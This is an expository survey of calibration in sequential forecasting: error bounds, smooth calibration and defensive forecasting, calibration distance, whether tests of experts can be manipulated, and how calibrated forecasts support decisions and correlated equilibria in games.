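A forecaster can offset past errors only if forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low in the same bin. When the high and low forecasts belong to different groups, they don't cancel, and each forecast that departs from the true probability adds to its group's expected error. A forecaster who always reports the true probability avoids this but still has chance error in about T^(1/3) bins. In both cases, at least one group has an error of order T^(2/3), and existing algorithms achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors.

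Calibration is easier on groups that depend only on outside information, such as the season. If the number of groups is fixed, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, and the exponent is the same as for ordinary calibration. But if the number of groups can grow as (log T)^3, Nature can again force an error of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

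## Calibration without randomness, under weaker definitions

Dawid's rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, defeats every deterministic forecaster because ordinary bins have sharp edges. Forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001 are nearly equal but fall into different bins, so Nature can make every day in one bin rainy and every day in the other dry. If the bins overlap, so that nearby forecasts share them, a forecaster can be calibrated without randomising, even when each forecast is published before Nature chooses the outcome. The calibration error also shrinks faster than any method can guarantee for ordinary calibration.

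### Bins that overlap

In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) describe a forecaster who said 30.01% on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, 80 of them rainy. It rained on 5% of the days with the first forecast and 80% of the days with the second, so the average calibration error was 0.33. Yet every forecast was about 30%, and it rained on exactly 30% of the 300 days.

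Tiny changes in the forecasts can also cause a large jump in the calibration error. Suppose half of the T days are rainy and the forecaster always says 0.5, which gives an error of zero. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, point out that if each forecast moves by a different tiny amount, every day gets its own bin and the cumulative error rises to about T/2. Sorting the forecasts into intervals only moves the jumps to the ends of the intervals.

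Smooth calibration removes the jumps by letting each day count towards nearby forecasts as well as its own. A common choice is a tent-shaped weight, which is 1 at the forecast being checked and falls in a straight line to 0 at some distance. If that distance is 0.05, then in the check at 0.30, a day with a forecast of 0.32 has a weight of 0.6 and a day with a forecast of 0.35 has a weight of 0. The forecaster is smoothly calibrated if the weighted frequency of rain is close to the weighted average forecast, on average over all the days.

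Two other definitions use the same idea:

- Weak calibration, which Kakade and Foster introduced, takes any weight w(p) that changes gradually with the forecast p. The sum of w(p)(y − p) over all days, divided by T, must become small.
- Continuous calibration divides each day among several bins, in fractions that add up to 1 and vary continuously with the forecast. The total error of the bins, divided by T, must tend to zero for every such system of bins.

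Foster and Hart proposed the third definition and showed that it implies the other two. Ordinary calibration is stronger than all three. Researchers who study rates use the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of the sum of f(p)(y − p) when the weight f(p) stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1.

Against Dawid's rule, a forecaster can now say 0.5001 on odd days and 0.4999 on even days, which makes the odd days dry and the even days rainy. Over a million days, the ordinary cumulative error is 500,100. The smooth calibration error is only about 50, because the weights of the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.0002, so the errors of each dry day and the rainy day after it almost cancel.

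This trick works against one particular Nature. A guarantee against all of them requires a general rule for choosing the forecast.

### Forecasting where the bet is zero

In Vovk and Shafer's game, a gambler announces a bet for every possible forecast, and the forecaster needs a random draw because the bets may jump from one forecast to the next. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, require the stake S(p) to vary continuously with the forecast p. A positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one a bet against it, and the gambler gains S(p)(y − p). The forecaster sees the whole function S and then chooses:

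1. If S is zero at some p, forecast that p. The gambler bets nothing.
2. If S is positive everywhere, forecast 1. The gambler gains nothing if it rains and loses S(1) if it is dry.
3. If S is negative everywhere, forecast 0. The gambler gains nothing if it is dry and loses money if it rains.

A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. The gambler's capital therefore never grows, whatever the outcome. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits this argument to Akimichi Takemura, who found it in 2004. In *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk (2006) calls continuity and randomisation two natural "cheats" that get around Dawid's example, and traces the use of continuity to work by Levin in 1976.

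To produce calibrated forecasts, the forecaster plays against an imaginary gambler who would grow rich if the forecasts were miscalibrated. Vovk and colleagues combine many small bets, each concentrated on a narrow range of forecasts, and simplify the total to

S(p) = sum over past days of exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/(4σ²)) × (yᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ and yᵢ are the forecast and outcome on day i. This is a sum of past errors in which forecasts near p count most, and σ sets how near. S(p) is positive where it has rained more often than forecast. A computer can find a zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1, and ten halvings narrow it down to about a thousandth.

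They tried the rule with σ = 0.01 on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on the proportion of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but stayed near 0.5 for a while on the way up.

The gambler's bets must depend on the forecast, or the goal is too easy to meet. Vovk considers a gambler who tests only whether the total number of rainy days matches the total of the forecasts. A forecaster can pass this test by forecasting 1/2 on the first day, and from then on 1 after a rainy day and 0 after a dry one. The totals never differ by more than 1/2, but if rainy and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is wrong.

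### Hedging without a draw

Forecast hedging with ordinary bins needs a random draw because a number between two neighbouring forecasts belongs to neither of their bins. Overlapping bins remove the need for a draw by including such a number in both.

The earlier record of 100 days shows the difference. It had 12 more rainy days than forecast in the bin for 0, 16 more in the bin for 0.5, and 21 fewer in the bin for 1. Now let each forecast divide its day between the two nearest bins, so that a forecast of 0.6 puts 80% of the day into the bin for 0.5 and 20% into the bin for 1. For a forecast c between 0.5 and 1, the weighted surplus of rainy days is

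16 × (2 − 2c) − 21 × (2c − 1).

It falls steadily from 16 to −21 and is zero at c = 0.716, which is the day's forecast. The day therefore counts 57% toward the bin for 0.5 and 43% toward the bin for 1.

| | Bin for 0 | Bin for 0.5 | Bin for 1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 16 | −21 | 841 |
| After rain | 12 | 16.16 | −20.88 | 841.04 |
| After a dry day | 12 | 15.59 | −21.31 | 841.26 |

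Either outcome improves one bin and worsens the other, and the two effects nearly cancel in the sum of squares. The sum grows by at most 1 a day, so it is at most T after T days, and the cumulative error of m bins is at most √(mT). With 11 bins centred on the tenths, this bound is about 3,300 after a million days, or 0.0033 a day.

The bounds for randomised methods limit the expected error, while this bound holds with certainty. It also has no term for the coarseness of the grid, because the forecast can lie anywhere between the centres of the bins. The error therefore tends to zero even if the bins stay fixed.

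If the weighted surplus is positive for every forecast, the forecaster says 1, as in defensive forecasting. With separate bins the surplus is never positive for every forecast, because the bin for 1 cannot contain more rainy days than forecast. An overlapping bin at 1 can have a positive surplus, because it also gives partial weight to days with lower forecasts.

Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives randomised forecasts from the deterministic ones. He starts with a gambler whose bets may be discontinuous, smooths the bets to make them continuous, and applies the deterministic method. When there are two outcomes, the resulting randomised forecast uses at most two values.

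### Three or more outcomes

With three possible outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, a forecast is a point in a triangle and the weighted surplus at each point is a vector instead of a number, so looking for a change of sign no longer works. Foster and Hart use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem of 1912, by which any continuous map of a triangle, or of any other closed, bounded convex set, into itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

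From this they derive that at some forecast the arrow either vanishes or points straight out of the triangle. No outcome then lies further in the direction of the arrow than the forecast, so the new error cannot reinforce the old ones. For two outcomes, the argument reduces to the three cases above. However, the forecaster must compute a fixed point every day.

### Forecasts that Nature may see

The hedging condition holds for each outcome when the forecast is deterministic, but only on average over the draw when it is randomised. An adversary therefore gains nothing from seeing a deterministic forecast before choosing the weather. Smooth calibration is possible even when publishing a forecast changes the outcome.

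Suppose that publishing a probability p of a bank run makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.4 then leads to a chance of 0.4 and is correct, while a forecast of 0.8 leads to a chance of only 0.6. A smoothly calibrated forecaster will eventually forecast close to 0.4 on most days, because any other forecast would be wrong whenever it was used. Foster and Hart show that, for every continuous reaction, most forecasts must be close to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the chance it produces. Smoothly calibrated forecasters therefore solve fixed-point problems, which explains why their forecasts can be hard to compute.

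Dawid's rule is a reaction to the forecast with a jump at 0.5, and no forecast is correct under it. If the gambler's bets cover arbitrarily narrow ranges, the forecasts of Vovk and colleagues approach 0.5. They are still biased, but an observer who can measure forecasts only to a finite precision cannot detect the bias.

Foster and Hart's 2018 procedure is deterministic. For any chosen tolerance, it uses only a fixed number of the most recent days of the record and picks its forecasts from a finite grid. A randomised forecaster can also meet the weaker definition even when its forecasts leak. Foster's 1999 algorithm does so because it randomises only between neighbouring values.

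### Announcing two forecasts

Gupta and Ramdas keep the ordinary bins and change what the forecaster announces. Each day the forecaster may give two neighbouring forecasts, such as 0.25 and 0.35, or equivalently the interval between them. The day counts towards whichever forecast is closer to the outcome, which is the higher one if it rains and the lower one if it is dry.

Their forecaster follows Foster's algorithm, but announces both of two neighbouring midpoints when the algorithm would draw at random between them. In the earlier example with two bins, the bin for 0.25 had 8 rainy days too many and the bin for 0.75 had 12 too few. If it rains, the 12 falls to 11.5, and if it stays dry, the 8 falls to 7.5. A random draw might instead have put the day in the bin whose error it increased.

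As a result, no bin is ever more than one day outside its interval. With m bins, the average error after T days exceeds the tolerance 1/(2m) by at most m/T, without randomness. For ten bins and a million days, the excess is at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0032 in the bound for Foster's randomised algorithm. Gupta and Ramdas suspect that no method can improve on the order 1/T, since the first day alone can cause an error of that size, but they leave the proof as an open problem.

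The method is fast because the outcome determines which end of the interval counts as the forecast. If the interval could be any width, announcing 0 and 1 every day would give no error. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a narrow interval is almost as useful to a listener as a single number, and compare its two ends to slightly different prices for buying and selling a bet on rain. However, a listener whose threshold for carrying an umbrella lies inside the interval does not know in advance which end to use.

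### Distance to the nearest calibrated forecasts

The two-forecast method also leads to a simple algorithm for single forecasts, which are judged by their calibration distance. This is the smallest total change, summed over all days, that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated in hindsight. In the example with 0.5001 and 0.4999, changing every forecast to 0.5 is enough, so the distance over a million days is at most 100.

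This distance is never larger than the cumulative calibration error, because replacing each forecast with the frequency in its bin gives calibrated forecasts at exactly that distance from the originals. It is also closely related to the smooth calibration error. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) introduces a lower distance, which allows each day's forecast to be split among several values, and shows that it is within a constant factor of the smooth calibration error. Qiao and Zheng show that the calibration distance exceeds the lower distance by at most a constant times √T.

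They also proved that a forecaster can keep the expected calibration distance to at most order √T. Their proof, like Hart's, uses the minimax theorem and gives no practical algorithm. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T + 1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical, deterministic algorithm and proves its bound in about a page.

They imagine a second forecaster who may wait for the outcome before choosing between two neighbouring values on the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. Each day this forecaster takes a neighbouring pair for which it has rained at least as often as forecast on past days given the lower value, and at most as often as forecast on past days given the upper value. The forecaster then picks the upper value if it rains and the lower one if it does not. Each new error offsets any existing error in its bin, so the number of rainy days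 in a bin never differs from the number forecast by more than one. The total error across the m + 1 bins is therefore at most m + 1.

The real forecaster keeps the imaginary forecaster's record and publishes either value of the pair before the outcome. The published forecast is at most 1/m away from the imaginary one, which adds up to at most T/m. The calibration distance is therefore at most

T/m + m + 1,

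or 2√T + 1 when m = √T. For a million days, this is 2,001, or 0.002 a day.

### Why the error cannot shrink faster

Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair can keep the calibration distance to the order of (log T)^(3/2), even though fair coin tosses force an ordinary calibration error of order √T.

The forecaster does this by adjusting forecasts slightly to offset past errors. Suppose it has rained on 50 more days than forecast after 10,000 forecasts of 0.5. Forecasting 0.51 on the next 5,000 days removes this surplus on average. Under ordinary calibration the correction would fail, because the days with a forecast of 0.51 would form a new bin with its own error. Under the weaker definition, the two forecasts are close enough for their errors to offset each other. Chance creates new errors, but they are smaller over a shorter period, and the forecaster can correct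 them too.

Qiao and Zheng's Nature therefore stops tossing coins early, as Qiao and Valiant's does. Once the distance reaches the order of T^(1/3), it keeps the weather constant to preserve the error. This proves that no forecaster can guarantee a distance of smaller order, which left a gap between T^(1/3) and √T.

In November 2026, Ji and Gu closed the gap with a Nature that makes corrections expensive. It keeps track of the surplus S, which is the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and sets the chance of rain to

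1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3.

Once the surplus reaches r in either direction, Nature stops tossing and preserves it in the same way.

For a million days, r is 333. When the surplus is 100, the chance of rain is 0.575, and a forecaster who wants to shrink the surplus has to forecast more than 0.575. When there have been too few rainy days, the chance is below 0.5, and the forecaster has to forecast even lower. So the high forecasts end up too high and the low forecasts too low. Weighting these errors by 1/2 − p, which is positive for low forecasts and negative for high ones, makes them add up instead of cancelling.

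A forecaster may overstate the chance of rain by 0.01 to make a correction. If the true chance is 0.5, the forecast is 0.51 and the weighted error grows by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a day. If the true chance is 0.575, the forecast is 0.585 and the weighted error grows by 0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085 a day. A forecaster who makes no corrections avoids this increase in error, but the surplus then has a substantial probability of reaching r by chance.

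Whatever the forecaster does, the expected smooth calibration error is at least (9/155)√T, or about 58 for a million days. The calibration distance is at least half as large, which gives a lower bound of about 29. The upper bound of 2,001 is about 70 times higher, but both bounds grow like √T. Ji and Gu developed the ideas for the proof of the lower bound partly with the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

| Requirement | Random draw needed | Upper bound | Lower bound |
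|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, error going to zero | yes | T^0.663 | T^0.544 |
| Ordinary calibration, error above a fixed tolerance | yes | √T | √T |
| The same, with two forecasts a day | no | constant | not known |
| Smooth calibration, or calibration distance | no | √T | √T |

The bounds are for cumulative errors and leave out constant factors.

### What the user gives up

A smoothly calibrated forecast of 30% is reliable only when averaged with nearby forecasts. In Foster and Hart's example, it rained on 80% of the days with a forecast of 29.99%.

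The loss is greatest for people who act on a sharp threshold. If the forecasts alternate between 0.5001 and 0.4999, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 is wrong every day, like the earlier traveller who relied on the mean forecasts.

Foster and Hart argue that the weaker definition does a decision maker very little harm, because someone whose forecast is close to the threshold is nearly indifferent between the two actions and can switch gradually from one to the other. If the traveller's chance of taking the umbrella rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at 55%, the traveller is wrong on 50.1% of days instead of all of them. So the argument holds only for people who respond gradually.

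Responding gradually has much the same effect as adding noise to the forecast, so in effect the listener supplies the randomness instead of the forecaster. It also cancels the gain in speed. Under Hartline, Wu and Yang's bound, forecasts at an average distance of order 1/√T from calibration can guarantee only a loss of order T^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than the T^(−1/3) that ordinary calibrated forecasts already guarantee. Over a million days, ignoring constants, the loss is about 0.03 a day instead of 0.01.

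## What calibration without knowledge proves, and what it is good for

Foster and Vohra's method requires no knowledge of the weather. Someone ignorant of meteorology can therefore become as well calibrated as someone who knows the true chance of rain every day, so a good calibration record does not prove that a forecaster understands the weather.

Poor calibration still counts against a forecaster, because anyone who states the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the ten-year forecasts of pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

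Foster and Hart think good calibration is common among forecasters, including FiveThirtyEight and the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, partly because it is easy to achieve. They don't suggest that these forecasters hedge on purpose.

### Checking rules

A tester can ask for more than calibration over the whole record. A checking rule uses the record so far to decide whether the next day counts, and the tester compares the average forecast on the selected days with the frequency of rain on those days. For example, if the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 repeats, a forecaster who always says 0.5 fails under a rule that selects the days after two dry days, because it rains on all of them.

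Adding checking rules makes it possible to detect more patterns, but some ignorant forecasters can still pass. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that for any countable list of rules (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some forecasting method passes them all on every sequence. Passing means that, on the days a rule selects, the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency tends to zero, provided the rule keeps selecting days. The list may contain every rule that a computer program can carry out.

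Lehrer's method is deterministic, and it is simple when there are two outcomes and a finite list of equally important rules. For each rule that selects today, the forecaster divides the average error so far by one more than the number of days selected. The forecaster then says 1 if the results add up to more than zero, and 0 if they add up to less. Suppose yesterday was dry and the record is as follows.

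| Rule | Days selected so far | Rainy days minus number forecast | Average error | Divided by days + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 99 | +2 | +0.020 | +0.0002 |
| Days after a dry day | 49 | −2 | −0.041 | −0.0008 |

The sum is negative, so the forecast is 0. If the day is dry, both average errors shrink. If it rains, the surplus under the first rule grows to 3 and the shortfall under the second shrinks to 1. The smaller shortfall matters more because the second rule has selected fewer days.

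These forecasts are nearly always 0 or 1, and the individual bins may be badly wrong. Lehrer's checking rules can depend on past outcomes and past forecasts but not on today's forecast, so the method passes and Dawid's counterexample does not apply.

In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra also split the selected days by forecast. One test might cover days that follow two dry days and have a forecast between 20% and 30%. Their forecaster has to randomise, and can then pass any countable list of such tests on every sequence. Foster and Vohra conclude that no computer could expose this forecaster in the long run by comparing forecasts with frequencies.

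However, the guarantee is only that at some distant date the forecasts will match what has happened. They may still be wrong about what comes next. Foster and Vohra note that a forecaster who passed every checking rule, rather than countably many, would also have to be right about the future.

A computer also cannot carry out the strongest version. V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, considered forecasters that draw their forecasts at random, with probabilities a program can calculate from past outcomes. He constructed a randomised program that, with probability close to one, produces a sequence on which every such forecaster fails some computable checking rule. The error remains at least 1/16 per day.

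### Tests that go beyond frequencies

Vovk and Shafer treat any statistical test as a betting strategy, and a forecaster passes if the gambler does not become infinitely rich. These tests can detect patterns that long-run frequencies miss. In T tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads keeps returning to about √(T ln ln T / 2) above and below T/2, which is a deviation of about 1,150 for a million tosses. A gambler can profit if the fluctuations are much smaller or larger than that, even if half the outcomes are heads in the long run.

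A gambler can combine two tests by putting half of the starting money into each test's betting strategy, since the total grows without limit if either half does. The gambler can also split the money among countably many tests. The forecaster then only has to keep the money in one combined strategy from growing without limit, which the randomised method can do.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a similar result for every test that ends on a fixed day. Such a test takes the forecasts and outcomes of n days and returns a pass or a fail. It can use any criterion, provided that a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. For each such test, some randomised method passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the weather.

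A test that lasts one day shows why. Suppose ε is 5% and the forecaster says 0.5. The tester has to pass them whether or not it rains, because otherwise an expert who correctly said 0.5 would fail half the time. Saying 0.5 is therefore always safe in a one-day test, but not in a ten-day test. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day gives ten rainy days in a row a chance of 1 in 1,024, so the tester can fail them after such a run without being unfair to experts.

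For longer tests, Sandroni uses the minimax argument, but the forecaster's goal is to pass the test rather than to keep the calibration error small. If Nature announced how it would choose the weather, the forecaster could state the true probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, so some randomised strategy does as well without the announcement. Sandroni uses Fan's 1953 version of the minimax theorem, which allows for infinitely many strategies.

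Keeping the test secret does not help if the forecaster knows the possible tests and their probabilities. Foster and Vohra point out that a random choice among tests that experts pass is itself a test that experts pass. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the field "strategic hypothesis testing" because the person being tested knows the test and adapts to it.

### Inspecting the whole method

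The theorem assumes that the test ends on a fixed day and uses only the forecasts actually made. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, drop both assumptions. Their forecaster must state a complete probability distribution over infinite sequences before the first day.

For each distribution, the tester specifies a meagre set of sequences that has probability one under that distribution. The forecaster passes if the actual sequence belongs to the set. If the forecaster treats each day's rain as a fair coin toss, the set could be all sequences in which half the days are rainy in the long run.

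An ignorant forecaster can pass some tests of this kind by choosing the distribution at random. To prevent this, Dekel and Feinberg assume the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. It implies that a Lusin set exists, which is an uncountable set of sequences that shares only countably many members with any meagre set. In their test, if the actual sequence belongs to the Lusin set, the forecaster passes only if the predicted distribution gave that exact sequence a positive probability.

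This does not lower a true expert's chance of passing, because it removes only countably many sequences from the passing set, each with probability zero. But an ignorant forecaster's random choice averages out to a single distribution, which can give a positive probability to only countably many individual sequences. The forecaster is certain to fail on the uncountably many other sequences in the Lusin set.

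The proof shows that such a test exists, but it gives a weather service little to use. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed another, which according to Foster and Vohra relies on the axiom of choice instead of the continuum hypothesis. Other versions fail an ignorant forecaster after finitely many days, with a small risk of failing an expert, but Foster and Vohra warn that this can take extremely long.

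These tests also depend on forecasts for weather that never occurred, such as what the forecaster would have said on Tuesday if Monday had been wet. Ignorant forecasters can again pass if the tester may use only forecasts that were actually made and must fail a forecaster within a finite time, if at all. Without the finite-time requirement, Foster and Vohra write, whether they can pass depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts.

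### Making the test hard to compute

Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, keep the fixed last day and limit the forecaster's computing power instead. Sandroni proved that a suitable randomised method exists, but not that anyone could carry it out.

In one of their tests, the tester reads the first part of the record as a number and the rest as a list of its possible prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, the forecaster fails if the forecasts gave this list a chance below ε, given the number. Experts rarely fail, because each number has only one correct list, and if an expert rightly gives that list a chance below ε, it will seldom appear.

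An ignorant forecaster must pass on every sequence, including those in which a large number is followed by its factors. The forecasts would have to give the correct factors a chance of at least ε for every number. Anyone could then find the factors by drawing lists at random from the forecasts, which takes about 20 attempts if ε is 5%. A fast forecaster who passed would therefore provide a fast method of factoring, which Fortnow and Vohra consider unlikely to exist. They also describe a test that does not rely on factoring, which an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but unlimited time.

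The tester needs little computation in both cases. But the factoring test can fail a forecaster only if the sequence contains a correct factorisation. Real weather will almost never produce a correct factorisation of a large number, so in practice nearly every forecaster would pass.

### Comparing several forecasters

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, found a more practical way to expose ignorance, which is to compare forecasters with each other. Suppose one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance of a rise in unemployment in months when another gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one expert is wrong, even if each is calibrated over their full record.

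In their cross-calibration test, each forecaster announces an interval of probabilities in every round. The test groups the rounds by the combination of intervals announced, like the joint bins used in calibeating. In every combination that keeps occurring, the event's long-run frequency must fall within a forecaster's interval for that forecaster to pass. A true expert passes with probability one whatever the others do. If a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster fails with probability one, except when the true distribution belongs to a meagre set.

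The forecasters must announce their forecasts at the same time, since otherwise an ignorant one could copy the expert. The result also depends on having a true expert among them. For cases without one, Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of the test that two ignorant forecasters will almost never both pass, but some true experts fail it too.

### What squared error can and cannot show

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart advise testing forecasters by their squared error rather than by calibration, because anyone can make the calibration score small. They argue that expertise shows in the refinement score, which depends on how well a forecaster sorts the days.

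Foster and Vohra point out that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one alone. If a fair coin toss decides whether it rains each day, a perfect expert has a squared error of about 0.25. In a desert where it rains at random on 5% of days, someone who looks up that figure and always forecasts 0.05 has an error of about 0.0475. To judge whether 0.25 is good, the tester would need to know how predictable the weather is.

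Comparing forecasters on the same days avoids this problem. Suppose one forecaster always states the true chance and another is always off by 0.1, which adds 0.01 a day to the expected squared error. After 400 days, the difference in their total squared error has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of at most 2, so a few hundred days are often enough to tell them apart.

Both recommendations hold, but for different purposes. A lower squared error shows that one forecaster did better than another, but not that either knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra add that an ignorant forecaster who knows both the rival's method and how the two will be compared faces an ordinary test again, so the earlier impossibility results apply.

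### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Calibration is more useful to people who have to act on a forecast. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs a traveller 0.3 a day and getting wet costs 1. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected cost equal to the chance of rain, so the traveller should carry it whenever that chance is above 0.3. Here are 100 days of perfectly calibrated forecasts:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Cost of carrying | Cost of not carrying | Traveller's choice |
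|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 15 | 5 | leave it |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 12 | carry it |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 6 | 16 | carry it |

The traveller's total loss is 5 + 9 + 6 = 20. Changing the decision for any of the three forecasts would have increased the loss, so there is no swap regret. The loss would have been 30 if the traveller had always carried the umbrella, and 33 if the traveller had never carried it.

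If the forecaster had said 0.2 instead of 0.4 on the 30 days in the middle row, the traveller would have left the umbrella at home and lost 12 instead of 9, a regret of 0.03 a day over the 100 days. In general, a wrong forecast leads this traveller to the worse choice only if 0.3 lies between the forecast p and the frequency f. The extra loss per day in that bin is then |f − 0.3|, which is at most |f − p|. The traveller's average regret is therefore at most the average calibration error, which is 0.06 in this case.

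The same forecasts are also useful to a traveller with different losses. If carrying the umbrella counts as a loss of 0.6, it is worth carrying only when the forecast is 0.8. The total loss is then 5 + 12 + 12 = 29, and again the traveller could not reduce it by changing the decision for any forecast.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove that a forecasting method is calibrated under all bounded proper losses if and only if everyone with a bounded utility has no regret from choosing the best decision for each forecast. Ordinary calibration is enough to guarantee this, and without it someone will have regret. For example, if it rains on 40% of the days with a 30% forecast, a traveller who carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 35% will leave it at home on those days and regret it.

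Foster and Hart use a stricter notion of regret than the usual one for decisions, which considers only changing a decision every time it was made. Suppose it had rained on only 6 of the 30 days with a forecast of 0.4. The first traveller carries the umbrella on all 50 days with a forecast of 0.4 or 0.8, for a total loss of 15. Leaving it at home on all 50 would have raised the loss to 22, so the traveller has no regret in the usual sense. But leaving it at home only on the days with a forecast of 0.4 would have reduced the loss to 12. Foster and Hart count this difference of 3 as regret, because the two groups of days had different forecasts.

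A traveller can have no regret and still have poor information. A forecaster who said 0.33 on all 100 days would also be calibrated, and the first traveller would carry the umbrella every day and pay 30 instead of 20. Both sets of forecasts are safe to act on, but only the earlier set helps the traveller tell wet days from dry ones.

Calibration also lets a business separate forecasting from decisions. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer that used an old, uncalibrated forecasting model for years. The team that ordered stock had learned to buy more than its forecasts indicated. The retailer then introduced a calibrated and much more accurate neural network, but it lost money until the team stopped making the old correction. If both models had been calibrated, the retailer would have gained from the change immediately.

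### Learning to play a game

A player can also forecast another player's moves. Two drivers meet at a crossing every day, and each can go or wait. A driver who goes while the other waits gains 1, a driver who waits gains nothing, and if both go, each loses 10. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go solves the problem, because neither driver gains by disobeying it as long as the other obeys.

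In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended move and has no swap regret. This means that no player could gain by replacing one recommended move with another while everyone else follows their recommendations.

In their 1997 paper, Foster and Vohra showed that players can reach correlated equilibria without a shared signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate them. If both players make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and always choose the best reply to their forecasts, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

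The proof uses the rounds in which a player chose a particular move. A driver should go if the chance q that the other goes is below 1/11, because going gains (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q on average. The forecast was therefore at most 1/11 in every round in which the driver went. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the fraction of those rounds in which the other driver also went was close to the average forecast, so it was at most about 1/11 too. Going was thus the right choice in hindsight, and the same reasoning applies to waiting and to any other game. The shared record of past moves serves as the common signal that the traffic light would otherwise provide.

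The rule for ties must be fixed because a player could otherwise break ties in ways that the forecasts do not explain. Suppose both players in matching pennies always forecast a 50% chance of heads, which makes them indifferent between heads and tails. If both show heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones, their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins match every time. The player who wants the coins to differ loses every round and would gain by reversing every move.

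Each player can make calibrated forecasts of the other's moves with a randomised method, whatever the other does. In fictitious play, a simpler way of learning, each player forecasts the other's next move from the overall frequencies of the other's past moves. These forecasts need not be calibrated, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players who use them never settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of independently chosen strategies in which each is a best reply to the others.

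Foster and Vohra proved that in almost every game, suitable calibrated forecasts can lead players to any of the correlated equilibria. Calibration alone therefore does not determine which one they reach, or guarantee that it is a Nash equilibrium.

Foster and Hart show a stronger result for deterministic forecasts that meet the weaker, continuous definition of calibration. Players whose strategies change gradually with these forecasts play close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. The shared record then determines both the forecasts and the strategies, so a forecast can be right only if it is close to the strategy it helps to bring about.
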